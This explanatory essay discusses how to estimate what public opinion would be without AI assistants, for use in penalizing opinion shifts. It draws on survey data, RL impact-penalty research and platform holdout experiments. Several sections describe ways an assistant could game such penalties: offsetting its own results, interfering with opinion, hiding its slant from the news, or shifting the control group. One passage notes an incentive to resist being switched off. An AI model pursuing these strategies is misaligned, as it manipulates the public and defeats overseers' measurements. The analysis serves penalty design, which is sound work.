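# Estimating what the public would have thought without AI assistants when almost everyone uses them

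## The missing comparison group

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions, draft text and summarize news. So many people use the same few assistants that a slant in the answers could shift public opinion as a whole, and a developer or regulator may want to discourage this. One way is to subtract a penalty from a system's score in training or evaluation. The penalty grows with the shift the system has caused in average opinion, so computing it requires knowing both what average opinion is now and what it would have been without the system. Nobody can observe the second. Researchers usually estimate it from people who have not been exposed to the thing under study, but when nearly everyone uses an assistant, hardly any such people are left.

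### The penalty formula

In its simplest form the penalty is a weight times a gap:

penalty = w × | observed average opinion − baseline |

The penalty measures how far opinion moves from the baseline. The weight w sets how much task performance the developer will give up to avoid one point of opinion change. The vertical bars take the absolute value of the gap, so a system that lowers support for a policy by 4 points incurs the same penalty as one that raises it by 4.

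Observed opinion is the easy part, since an ordinary national survey measures it well. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a study by the polling organization Pew Research Center, questioned 5,119 US adults in February 2026 with a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. No survey of that kind exists for the baseline, which is a counterfactual: what would have happened had something been different, here had the AI system been absent. (Opinion on the day before the system's release is a rival candidate, though a penalty built on it would also charge the system for later events.)

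An error in the baseline makes the penalty wrong too. Suppose 59% of people support some policy, 52% would have supported it without AI, and w is 2. The penalty is then 2 × (59 − 52) = 14. An analyst who mistakenly puts the baseline at 56% calculates a penalty of only 6, which leaves more than half of the system's effect unpenalized.

### Random assignment, direct effects and spillover

No one can observe the same person both using an assistant for a year and going without it for that same year. Experimenters instead compare groups. They take, say, 10,000 people and toss a coin for each, giving an assistant to those who get heads and withholding it from those who get tails, who form the control group. Because the toss doesn't depend on age, schooling or prior opinion, both groups start with nearly the same average on all of these, and on traits nobody thought to record. If their opinions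 differ a year later, the cause is either the assistant or chance in the assignment, and chance matters less the larger the groups are.

Such an experiment measures the direct effect, which is the change in a person's opinion caused by that person's own use of an assistant. Other people's use can also change someone's opinion, and this is called spillover. For example, a man who has never used a chatbot still reads posts that his friends drafted with one and argues with colleagues who consulted one. The penalty concerns the total effect, which is average opinion if everyone used assistants minus average opinion if nobody did. Randomly assigning individuals does not measure the total effect, because spillover reaches both users and controls and cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one group's average opinion from the other's.

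Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, describe one way spillover could happen. They asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the voice and meaning of the human text, and scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The edits shifted the opinions expressed. For example, Google's gemma-3-12b-it pushed posts toward "in favor" on every topic it was given to improve except atheism, where it pushed them toward "against". People who read such posts see the altered opinion even if they don't use AI themselves.

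To work out where this leads, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of opinion in networks, due to Friedkin and Johnsen. At each step a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the opinions their contacts appear to hold:

new opinion = s × own starting opinion + (1 − s) × average of contacts' opinions as edited by AI

Here s is the person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. Suppose everybody starts at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a stubbornness of 0.2, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 70. The first round of edits turns 50 into 52. But people drift toward what they read and write their next posts from the new position, and the AI edits those posts too. Opinion settles at about 55.7, so an initial distortion of 2 points per post has become a shift of nearly 6. The amplification in Tsirtsis and colleagues comes from the same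 loop, which they also ran on real network data. They measured a slant in texts and simulated its spread, but did not track the opinions of human readers, so their work makes spillover plausible but does not establish its size.

### A running example with known effects

With real populations nobody knows the right answer, which makes it hard to see how far a method misses. An invented population avoids the difficulty. In this one, support for a policy starts at 50%. Events that have nothing to do with AI add 2 points. Using an assistant adds 3 points to the user's support, the direct effect. Other people's use adds 4 points times p to everyone's support, users and non-users alike, where p is the adoption share: the fraction of the population that uses assistants, from 0 to 1. Average support is therefore

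50 + 2 + 3p + 4p = 52 + 7p

The figure would be 52% without AI and is 59% at full adoption, so the total effect is 7 points. The table gives the figures at several levels of adoption, assuming that chance alone decides who uses an assistant.

| Adoption share (p) | Support among users | Support among non-users | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no users | 52% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 54% | 55.5% |
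| 0.95 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 58.65% |
| 1 | 59% | no non-users | 59% |

Wherever both groups exist, users are 3 points above non-users. This gap equals the direct effect but is less than half of the total effect. As adoption rises, non-users move away from the 52% they are supposed to represent, reaching 55.8% at 95% adoption.

The example is simpler than reality in at least one respect, since its spillover grows in strict proportion to p. In the small network case above, opinion settles at about 53.3 when the AI edits only half of everyone's incoming posts. Half the exposure therefore produces 3.3 of the 5.7 points, somewhat more than half the shift.

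### How close use is to universal

Near-universal use is still a projection for most of the world. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults ever use a chatbot and about a quarter use one daily. Use has grown quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT use at 18% of adults in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, although Pew changed the question's wording in 2026.

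The European Union's numbers are lower and older. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 survey. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide were using such tools in June 2026, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which would be roughly one in seven people alive.

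These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Microsoft estimates use from anonymized data on its own products, correcting for its share of the device market, internet access and population, according to JC's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual* (2026), a Brazilian press report. Its estimate for the United States in the first quarter of 2026 was 31.3%, while Pew's survey that February found 49%. Pew asks whether people "ever use" a chatbot and Microsoft counts use within the period, which probably accounts for part of the difference. In the running example, changing only p, from 0.31 to 0.49, adds more than a point to the shift attributed to AI.

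Use for politics is rarer still. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that in mid-October, 8% of adults were consulting chatbots about the midterm elections. Of those, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. But an assistant may also affect political views in conversations that nobody would describe as political.

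Counting chatbot users also misses people who see AI text without looking for it. Six in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, three in ten said they do not, and one in ten were unsure. At most 40% of adults, therefore, neither use a chatbot nor knowingly read AI summaries, compared with the roughly half who appear unexposed when judged by chatbot use alone. The true share is smaller than 40% if some who skip the summaries use chatbots.

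### Why non-users make a poor control group

The half of American adults who still don't use chatbots are an unreliable comparison group, even if they remain available for a few years. They selected themselves rather than being randomly assigned, and they differ from users in ways related to their opinions.

Users and non-users differ most plainly in age. Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) reports that 66% of American adults under 30 use chatbots, against 23% of those 65 and older. In the EU, Eurostat found that use drops from 64% of people aged 16 to 24 to 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Use also varies with education, as 49% of Europeans with a high level of formal education had used generative AI, against 26% of those with a medium level and 22% of those with little or none. Use was 48% in Denmark but 18% in Romania, so a European comparison of users with non-users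 is partly a comparison of northern with southern and eastern Europe. In the American data, use was 41% in the lower income tier and 66% in the upper. Use barely differs by party. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents who lean toward each party. This removes one obvious source of distortion on partisan questions but none of the others.

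The running example shows how comparing users with non-users can overstate AI's effect. Assume for now that there is no spillover and that the population is split into equal halves, younger and older. At the start, 60% of the younger half and 40% of the older half support the policy, so overall support is still 50%. Assistants are used by 70% of the younger half and 30% of the older half, a slightly steeper age divide than the American one. Because users are mostly young, 54% of them supported the policy before AI had any influence, compared with 46% of non-users. Outside events then add 2 points to both groups, and AI's direct effect adds 3 points among users, bringing support to 59% among users and 48% among non-users. The difference is 11 points, although the true direct effect is only 3. A penalty that used the non-users' 48% as its baseline would measure a 5.5-point gap from the overall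 average of 53.5%, although AI moved that average by only 1.5 points.

The error is not always in the same direction. If older people are the policy's supporters, the same steps put support at 51% among users and 56% among non-users, so an assistant that raised support appears to have lowered it by 5 points. Restoring spillover would not correct this, because at this level of adoption it adds 2 points to both groups and leaves the false difference unchanged.

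An analyst can try to fix this by comparing users and non-users of the same age. This works perfectly in the invented population because the groups there differ only in age. In real populations, they also differ in other ways. In Gottfried and colleagues' data, for example, adults under 30 and upper-income adults use chatbots at the same rate, 66%, but 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of upper-income adults. An analyst who compared young adults with older ones would conclude that chatbot use goes with pessimism about AI, while one who compared rich adults with poor ones would conclude the opposite.

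Adjusting for age and income together would be better, but users and non-users also differ in their attitudes. Among American non-users, 60% give lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, 54% worry about their personal information and 45% do not trust chatbots to be accurate, according to Pew Research Center. Such distrust could easily go along with distrust of newspapers, experts or government, and few surveys measure it well enough to correct for it. If non-users in the invented population had started only 2 points less supportive than users of the same age, the age-adjusted difference would be 5 points instead of 3, and researchers could not detect the error from the data.

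As adoption rises, non-users become a worse comparison group. In the February survey, 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year and only 5% thought it very likely, so those who remain will increasingly be people determined not to use assistants. There will also be too few of them to measure precisely. The Pew sample contained 2,502 non-users, enough for a margin of error of 2.2 points. At 95% adoption, a sample of the same total size would contain about 256, and the margin would widen to roughly 7 points, as large as the total effect in the running example.

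## Which world without AI a penalty should use

The running example has only one world without AI, where support for the policy is 52%. A developer working with real data has to choose among several. They could compare today's opinion with opinion before the system's release, in a world where the system never ran, or in a world where it stopped responding last month. The choice affects both the size of the penalty and what a system can do to reduce it.

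AI safety researchers have worked through this choice for robots in small simulated worlds. They worry about side effects. For example, a robot might break a vase while carrying a box across a room because its instructions never mentioned the vase. An impact penalty discourages such damage without a list of everything the robot should leave alone.

### Three baselines from reinforcement learning

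Reinforcement learning trains an agent, meaning a program that acts step by step, by giving it numerical rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step t:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the agent's action and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far the world is from the baseline, and β sets how much that distance costs. The opinion penalty is a special case in which d is the gap in average opinion and β is the weight w. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

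- **Starting state:** s′ₜ = s₀, the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action.

The starting-state baseline can penalize an agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of their test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. But eating the sushi irreversibly changes the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Stopping a change that would have happened without the agent is called interference. On a scale where 0 means interference and 1 means ideal behavior, two of the three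 ways of measuring distance scored 0 with this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, every version scored close to 1.

The inaction baseline has a different fault. It can lead an agent to undo the results of its own task to return to the baseline, which is called offsetting. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it makes the world differ from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every step while that difference remains. If the penalty is 2 points per step and 15 steps remain, an agent that leaves the vase off the belt loses 30 of its 50 points, while one that returns to the baseline within 3 steps loses at most 6. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents did take the vase off, collect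 the reward and put the vase back.

Some penalties did not cause offsetting because they counted only irreversible losses, and an agent can put a lifted vase back. Every penalty that used the absolute value of the change did cause offsetting, and the opinion penalty also uses an absolute value. The stepwise baseline removed the problem in all versions because the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it earns the reward.

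### The same baselines applied to opinion

At full adoption in the running example, support is 59%, up from 50% at the start. The starting-state baseline therefore gives a gap of 9 points, including 2 that come from events unrelated to AI. Worse, it creates an incentive to counteract those events. A system that did so and held support at 50% would incur no penalty, even though it had prevented people from changing their minds in response to the news.

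*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise test for whether a system has an incentive to interfere. The test removes the task reward, keeps only the reward or penalty for side effects, and checks whether any other course of action then scores better than the default, such as doing nothing. With the starting-state baseline, a silent system lets support drift to 52%, a gap of 2 points, while a system that freezes opinion has no gap, so the incentive exists. With the inaction baseline, silence gives a gap of zero, so nothing can score better.

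The inaction baseline also gives the right figure, since 59 − 52 is the total effect of 7 points. Its weakness is again offsetting. Suppose a user asks what a proposed flood barrier would cost, and an accurate answer makes her more favorable to it. Once the assistant has earned its reward for the answer, it can reduce its penalty by raising an unrelated doubt about the barrier in a later conversation. It could also make a different user less favorable instead, because the penalty depends only on average opinion.

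However, offsetting is sometimes desirable. If the assistant gave a million people a wrong figure for the cost, everyone would want it to undo the effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) separates the cases by whether an effect is a consequence of completing the task. If an agent's task is to take a vase off a belt to keep it intact, it shouldn't then undo that result. If the agent opens a door on its way to the shop, it can close the door again without harm, because opening it was only a means to the task. The penalty formula doesn't distinguish these cases.

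*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) proposes leaving this to the task reward. If the agent earned points for as long as the vase stayed intact, it would lose more points by putting the vase back than it would gain by avoiding the penalty. Lindner and colleagues object that such rewards may be high enough for an agent to ignore harm that follows the task, and that an agent which goes on earning after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They add that many tasks have no finished state to reward. This last objection applies to assistants, which earn their scores one conversation at a time. An assistant that went on earning points for as long as users believed its answer would have an incentive to maintain that belief, and the penalty is supposed to prevent such incentives.

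Another weakness of the inaction baseline is that it penalizes the system for other people's reactions to it. Suppose newspapers notice a slant in AI answers and start a public debate that changes opinion. The debate would not occur in a world without AI, so the penalty counts its effects as the system's own, and the system may be able to lower its penalty by keeping the slant out of the news.

The gap measured with the stepwise baseline depends on how opinion shifts over time. Suppose the 7 points build up evenly over ten months and the developer computes the penalty monthly. With the inaction baseline, the gap is 0.7 points in the first month and 7 in the tenth, and it remains 7 for as long as the shift lasts. The stepwise baseline compares the actual world with one in which the assistant was silent for the latest month only, so the gap is 0.7 points each month and falls to zero once opinion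 settles. These monthly penalties add up to the correct 7 points, and the assistant gains nothing by reversing a shift for which it has already been penalized.

### Delayed effects and simulated inaction

The monthly penalties add up to the right total only if every effect appears in the same month as the action that caused it. Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Once the vase is falling, it will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase and the agent is not penalized.

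Like the vase's fall, spillover from earlier answers happens whether or not the assistant speaks in a given month. Suppose the direct effect of 3 points appears at once and the other 4 points appear a month later, after users have talked to friends and posted what they learned. The stepwise penalties then add up to 3 points instead of 7, the same shortfall as in a comparison of users with non-users.

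The usual reply is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, which researchers call an inaction rollout. The analyst runs one simulation from the world after the agent's latest action and another from the world in which the agent skipped that action. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized for the break when it lets go. Comparing the two simulations at one future date is simple but misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, giving step k a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and the one-month delay above, the average captures 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 of the 7 points.

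Rollouts can still leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open its front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With a rollout, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode.

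An assistant could face the same choice after a mistake. Suppose it gives a false answer in March that will add 1 point to support as it spreads in April. The rollout adds 1 point to the assistant's penalty in March. In April the spread is the default outcome, so a correction that removed the point of support would count as a new deviation and add another 1 to the penalty. The assistant's total penalty would be 2 points if it corrected itself and 1 if it kept quiet. With the inaction baseline, the correction would lower its penalty.

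A rollout also assumes that the agent never acts again. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, which looks disastrous if the agent cannot prepare its landing in the simulation. Similarly, an assistant that presents the case for a policy in one message and the case against it in the next would look one-sided if the simulation stopped it after the first. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual behavior instead of inaction.

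Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a variant, the future-inaction baseline, which drops the past altogether. Starting from the present state sₜ, the baseline for τ steps ahead is

s′ₜ₊τ = the state reached from sₜ after τ steps in which the agent does nothing

The analyst now only has to predict what will happen if the agent stops, rather than work out what would have happened without it. After a decade of heavy use, predicting next year's opinion without assistants is probably easier than reconstructing ten years of history without them.

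The drawback of the future-inaction baseline is that it never penalizes the system for shifts it has already caused. Suppose a developer compares a year of continued use with a year without the assistants. If the 7-point shift in the running example would persist without them, support is 59% either way and the gap is zero. If the shift would fade within months, the gap grows toward 7 points. The baseline therefore measures how fast opinion would revert, and a system that had changed minds permanently would receive the smallest penalty.

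Evaluating a whole year at once also brings back offsetting within that year. Naiff and Goel consider this tolerable over short periods, when an agent may just be closing a door it opened. Over long periods it can do serious harm, because people may have made decisions based on the change the agent made. If someone joined a party or moved house because of a belief they got from an assistant, the assistant doesn't help them by trying to restore their earlier belief.

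### Silence can be harmful, and a penalty can encourage it

All of these baselines except the starting state treat doing nothing as the standard. Lindner and colleagues object that inaction is not always safe, since an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. The stepwise baseline is especially prone to this problem because it is calculated by supposing that the agent stops acting mid-drive, but the inaction baseline has it too if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving. Krakovna and colleagues note that if doing nothing on a winding road always leads to a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway.

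Something similar could happen with news. Suppose most people have given up newspapers and rely on assistants, and a false rumor about an epidemic begins to spread. If the assistants were unavailable that week, the public would be badly misinformed. Against this baseline, an assistant that repeated half of the rumor would appear to do no damage. A world in which assistants never existed is a better baseline here, since people there would presumably still read newspapers.

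A defender of the inaction baseline can answer that it is meant to represent what happens by default, not a safe or desirable world. Replying to comments on her post, Vika explains that the baseline serves to filter out effects the agent did not cause. This answer is fair if the penalty only has to assign responsibility, but it is less convincing for a developer who wants to steer a system's behavior, because the penalty will push the system toward the default whether or not the default is desirable.

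Lindner and colleagues also argue that a penalty can reward inaction. In some environments, tiny disturbances grow into large differences, so almost any action takes the world far from the baseline. Suppose a single news story adds either 0 or 4 points to support, and small accidents decide which. A silent system leaves the story unchanged from the baseline and incurs no penalty. A system that answers one harmless question may change those accidents, so half of the time support ends up 4 points from the baseline. The system has no systematic effect on opinion, but the expected gap is 2 points. If the weight w is high, silence is then the best policy, but lowering w also reduces the penalty for real manipulation.

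The remedy is to compare averages over many possible worlds instead of two particular ones. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) make the comparison this way in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. He votes for a different candidate partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and his vote decides the election. They argue that the breakfast should not count as having a high impact, because no one could have predicted its effect. In our example, support averaged over both versions of the news story is 52% with or without the harmless answer, so the gap disappears.

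Averaging leaves some random error. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, defines the inaction baseline as a set of 1,000 sampled states. When a world contains random elements, two such sets still differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, even though the agent did nothing in either. This difference shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. An opinion penalty would need to allow for similar error, or it would penalize AI systems for random variation.

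Another objection is that a penalty based on the size of a change treats good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of its waste. The AI might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Similarly, an assistant would incur the same penalty for correcting a widespread error about crime rates as for spreading an error of equal size.

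*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares worlds by value instead of distance. Its "baseline value" is how good things would be, according to human preferences, if nobody deployed the agent, and only outcomes worse than that count as detrimental. A penalty based on this definition would be zero for an assistant that left the public better informed. But someone would have to judge which opinions are better, and developers who penalize every shift in opinion usually do so to avoid that judgment.

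Researchers have not settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction, on the grounds that an agent should not be penalized repeatedly for one action, or at all for not acting. Marklund and colleagues return to a world without the agent, and they model it with separate rules for how the world changes instead of adding a do-nothing action. The distinction matters for assistants because people behave differently when an assistant is available but silent than when nobody has built one. For public opinion, the inaction baseline has the strongest case because only it recovers the 7 points without an assumption about timing, but it does not specify exactly what is absent.

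### Four meanings of "without the system"

"Without the agent" has one meaning for a robot in a grid world but at least four for a commercial product, and each gives a different penalty even when the analyst uses the inaction baseline throughout. The table applies these meanings to the running example at full adoption, where support is 59%. The second column lists additional assumptions, which are invented like the rest of the example.

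| What "without the system" means | Added assumption | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistants exist | none | 52% | 7 points |
| This provider is absent and its users switch to a rival | the rival's answers have the same slant | 59% | 0 points |
| The same assistant answers neutrally | neutral answers add 2 points, because users learn facts that favor the policy | 54% | 5 points |
| The previous version stays in place | the previous version added 6 points | 58% | 1 point |

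Comparing current public opinion with a world without assistants measures the total effect of AI as a whole. That world is also the furthest from any decision a single company could make.

A world in which one provider disappears is closer to a real possibility, but its users would open a competitor's app the same day. Armstrong and Levinstein's definition has a similar problem. They imagine that the signal to switch on the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, and their baseline is the world in which the signal is blocked. In a footnote, they concede that people would then probably just try turning the AI on again.

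Comparing an assistant with a neutral version of itself isolates the slant in its answers and leaves out the influence that any informative assistant would have. This seems the fairest standard for a penalty meant to change how a system answers, but neutral is hard to define. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the human draft as the standard in their study of AI-edited posts, but an answer to a question has no such original. A commenter on Vika's post suggested training a simpler policy to represent what would normally happen and using it as the baseline instead of inaction. For an assistant, this would mean building a reference model, whose own slant would then count as neutral.

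The previous version is the easiest standard to observe because the developer still has it, but small gaps at each release can add up to a large drift that no single comparison shows.

### Rivals that would have had the same effect

Suppose two providers, A and B, each serve half of the population, and their answers have the same slant. If A closed, all of its users would move to B, adoption would remain at 100% and support would stay at 59%. A's own effect is zero, and so is B's by the same reasoning. But if both closed, support would be 52%, so their combined effect is 7 points. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning that either provider alone would have been enough to produce it, so a regulator who penalized each provider for its own effect would collect nothing.

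The result changes little if some of A's users don't switch to B. If four in five switched and the rest gave up assistants, adoption would fall to 90% and support to 58.3%. A's own effect would be 0.7 points, and the separate effects of A and B would add up to 1.4 points, a fifth of their joint effect.

A formal result in *Performative Power* (2022), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, points to the same conclusion. The paper defines a measure of a firm's ability to steer a population. A monopoly can have a lot of this power, but two firms can be enough to reduce it to zero if they compete for participants and offer perfect substitutes. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares this to Joseph Bertrand's model of price competition, in which two firms selling identical goods are enough to eliminate profit.

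This result concerns what one firm can achieve by its own choices and does not rule out a large common effect. If A and B train on similar text and end up with similar slants, opinion could move by 7 points even if neither could steer anyone on its own. Competition may also do less to correct slant than to correct prices, because customers notice when a shop charges more, but users may not notice when an answer leans to one side.

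Whether the effect is overdetermined depends on which world the analyst compares with. Suppose A keeps its users but starts answering neutrally, while B does not change. The table assumes that neutral answers add 2 points at full adoption and slanted ones add 7. Half of each gives support of 52 + 1 + 3.5 = 56.5%, so A's slant accounts for 2.5 points. B's slant accounts for the other 2.5 of the full 5. Making A neutral therefore changes opinion in this case, even though removing A would not. The two effects would add up to less than 5 points only if A's users disliked neutral answers and left for B.

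A regulator who wants to divide the whole 7 points needs another rule. Game theorists often use the Shapley value, which is the average amount a participant adds across every order in which the participants could arrive. Whichever provider comes first adds 7 points and the other adds nothing, so each provider's share is 3.5 points. The shares always add up to the joint effect, but computing them requires an estimate of opinion without any assistants.

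### The incentive created by a measured baseline

The penalties so far assume that the analyst knows the baseline. If a control group that doesn't use the assistant supplies the estimate, the penalty becomes

penalty = w × | average opinion of users − average opinion of controls |

In the running example this gap is 3 points at every level of adoption, because any influence that reaches users and controls equally, including spillover, cancels out. The system's penalty is therefore the same whether other people's use adds 4 or 20 points to everyone's support.

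This gives a system a way to move opinion with little penalty. If it argues with its users, they come to differ from the control group, and it is penalized by w for every point of difference. If it helps them write persuasive posts, the posts also affect controls who read them, and the penalty doesn't count any shift the two groups share. A system whose task score rises when opinion moves, as it might when a client has paid for an advertising campaign, therefore does better under this penalty by influencing everyone than by influencing only its users.

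Moving the control group can even reduce the penalty. At 95% adoption, support is 58.8% among users and 55.8% among non-users, so the penalty is 6 when w is 2. Now suppose the system adds another 3 points among non-users only, for example through AI summaries in search results. Both groups are then at 58.8%, and the penalty falls to zero. But average support rises from 58.65% to 58.8%, so the true shift grows from 6.65 to 6.8 points.

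With randomly assigned groups, a system with no task gains nothing by shifting both groups equally. If it stays silent, the two groups have the same average and the penalty is already zero. By the test that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, such a penalty creates no incentive to interfere, although it doesn't discourage equal shifts either.

Self-selected groups are a worse basis for the penalty. In the earlier example with younger users and older non-users, 54% of users and 46% of non-users supported the policy before AI had any influence. A silent system would be penalized for this 8-point difference, which it did not cause, and could lower its penalty by making the young and the old think alike.

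This can happen even if the system doesn't understand the penalty. Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so it will favor answers that users like to share if those answers happen to widen the measured gap less than answers that persuade only the reader. Naiff and Goel describe a related weakness, in which an agent that calculates its impact with its own model of the world can lower its penalty by changing that model. Here the control group serves as the model, so the system can lower its penalty by changing what people in that group think.

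As a precaution, a developer could keep the gap between users and controls out of training and use it only to audit finished systems. Wainwright and Eckersley reserve their measure of side effects for testing in the same way, because agents trained on it would learn to satisfy the measure without becoming safer in general. This would weaken the pressure to shrink the measured gap but not remove it, since a company that repeatedly releases whichever version passes the audit is also selecting for a small measured gap. In the running example, the auditor would also still measure a gap of 3 points when the true shift is 7, unless they can find a control group that the system's influence does not reach.

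## Groups kept off a system from the start

A developer can create a control group, called a holdout group, before its product spreads. At launch, it picks a small random set of people, keeps them off the system for years and asks them the same survey questions as everyone else. Random selection avoids the self-selection that makes ordinary non-users a poor control group.

The comparison has to run for years because some effects build slowly. A 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora found that listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long experiment would have suggested. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a 2024 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, cites this result and describes a still longer experiment at Facebook.

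### How a holdout works

In the final version of that paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) explain how Facebook builds its group. The company gives each new account an ID number and passes that number through a hash, a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the outputs ran from 0 to 999, for example, the company could hold out the 0.5% of accounts with a result below 5. An account stays in its group for as long as it exists, and new members keep joining both groups.

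But the assignment applies to an account, and one person can have several. A held-out Facebook user who opens a second account has a 99.5% chance of being put in the ordinary group. The problem is worse for an assistant, which people can often reach without logging in, through a phone's built-in features or through another company's product that runs on the same model. To keep someone out everywhere, the developer would have to recognize them on every device, which means tracking a person who isn't a customer.

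People kept off an assistant are also harder to survey, because they never log in to it. Facebook's held-out users still open Facebook, so the company can put a survey invitation at the top of their newsfeed. An assistant's developer would need to recruit a panel before launch, record each member's contact details, ask for their opinions, and only then assign access at random. The early survey also makes the later comparison more precise, because the analyst can subtract much of the variation in opinion that existed beforehand.

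People kept off an AI assistant would also know that they had been refused it, whereas Facebook's users do not know which group they are in. Someone who cannot open an assistant that all their friends use may resent being excluded. That resentment could change their answer to a question such as whether the government should regulate AI companies.

### Facebook users without ads

Facebook has kept its holdout since 2013, partly to check that its systems work as expected. Held-out users see no ads in their newsfeed but otherwise use the same Facebook as everyone else. At 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users in 2022, the holdout would be about 14.5 million people.

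That spring, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. They invited people from both groups in 13 countries to a survey and offered each participant a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. The company later paid a small random sample of those who accepted and stayed off Facebook, so the offers were not purely hypothetical. The researchers used 53,083 answers to estimate the sum at which half of the users would refuse.

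This median valuation was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads ran from −$3.06 to $1.25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable difference of $3.18, or about 10% of the valuation, meaning that the survey had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size or larger. A large effect of ads is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed an effect of a dollar.

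In the holdout experiment, people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who did not, even though the two groups valued it about equally. So a developer with detailed usage logs would still have to ask people what they think.

### Twitter users with a chronological feed

In 2016 Twitter began using machine learning to rank posts in users' main feeds, but it left a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed.

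The researchers measured reach, meaning how many people in a group encountered a given set of posts. A post counted as encountered if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If 10% of the chronological group and 15% of the ranked group encountered a politician's posts, the amplification was 50%. The researchers calculated this for 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Canada, for example, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the seventh country, the difference was not significant. When they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification.

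These numbers all measure exposure. Nobody asked the 2 million account holders what they thought of the Conservatives or the Liberals, so the study cannot show whether seeing more of a party's posts made anyone support that party. A later study, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), compared real users' ranked and chronological feeds in February 2023 and again found that ranking favored right-leaning accounts, but it also measured visibility rather than opinion.

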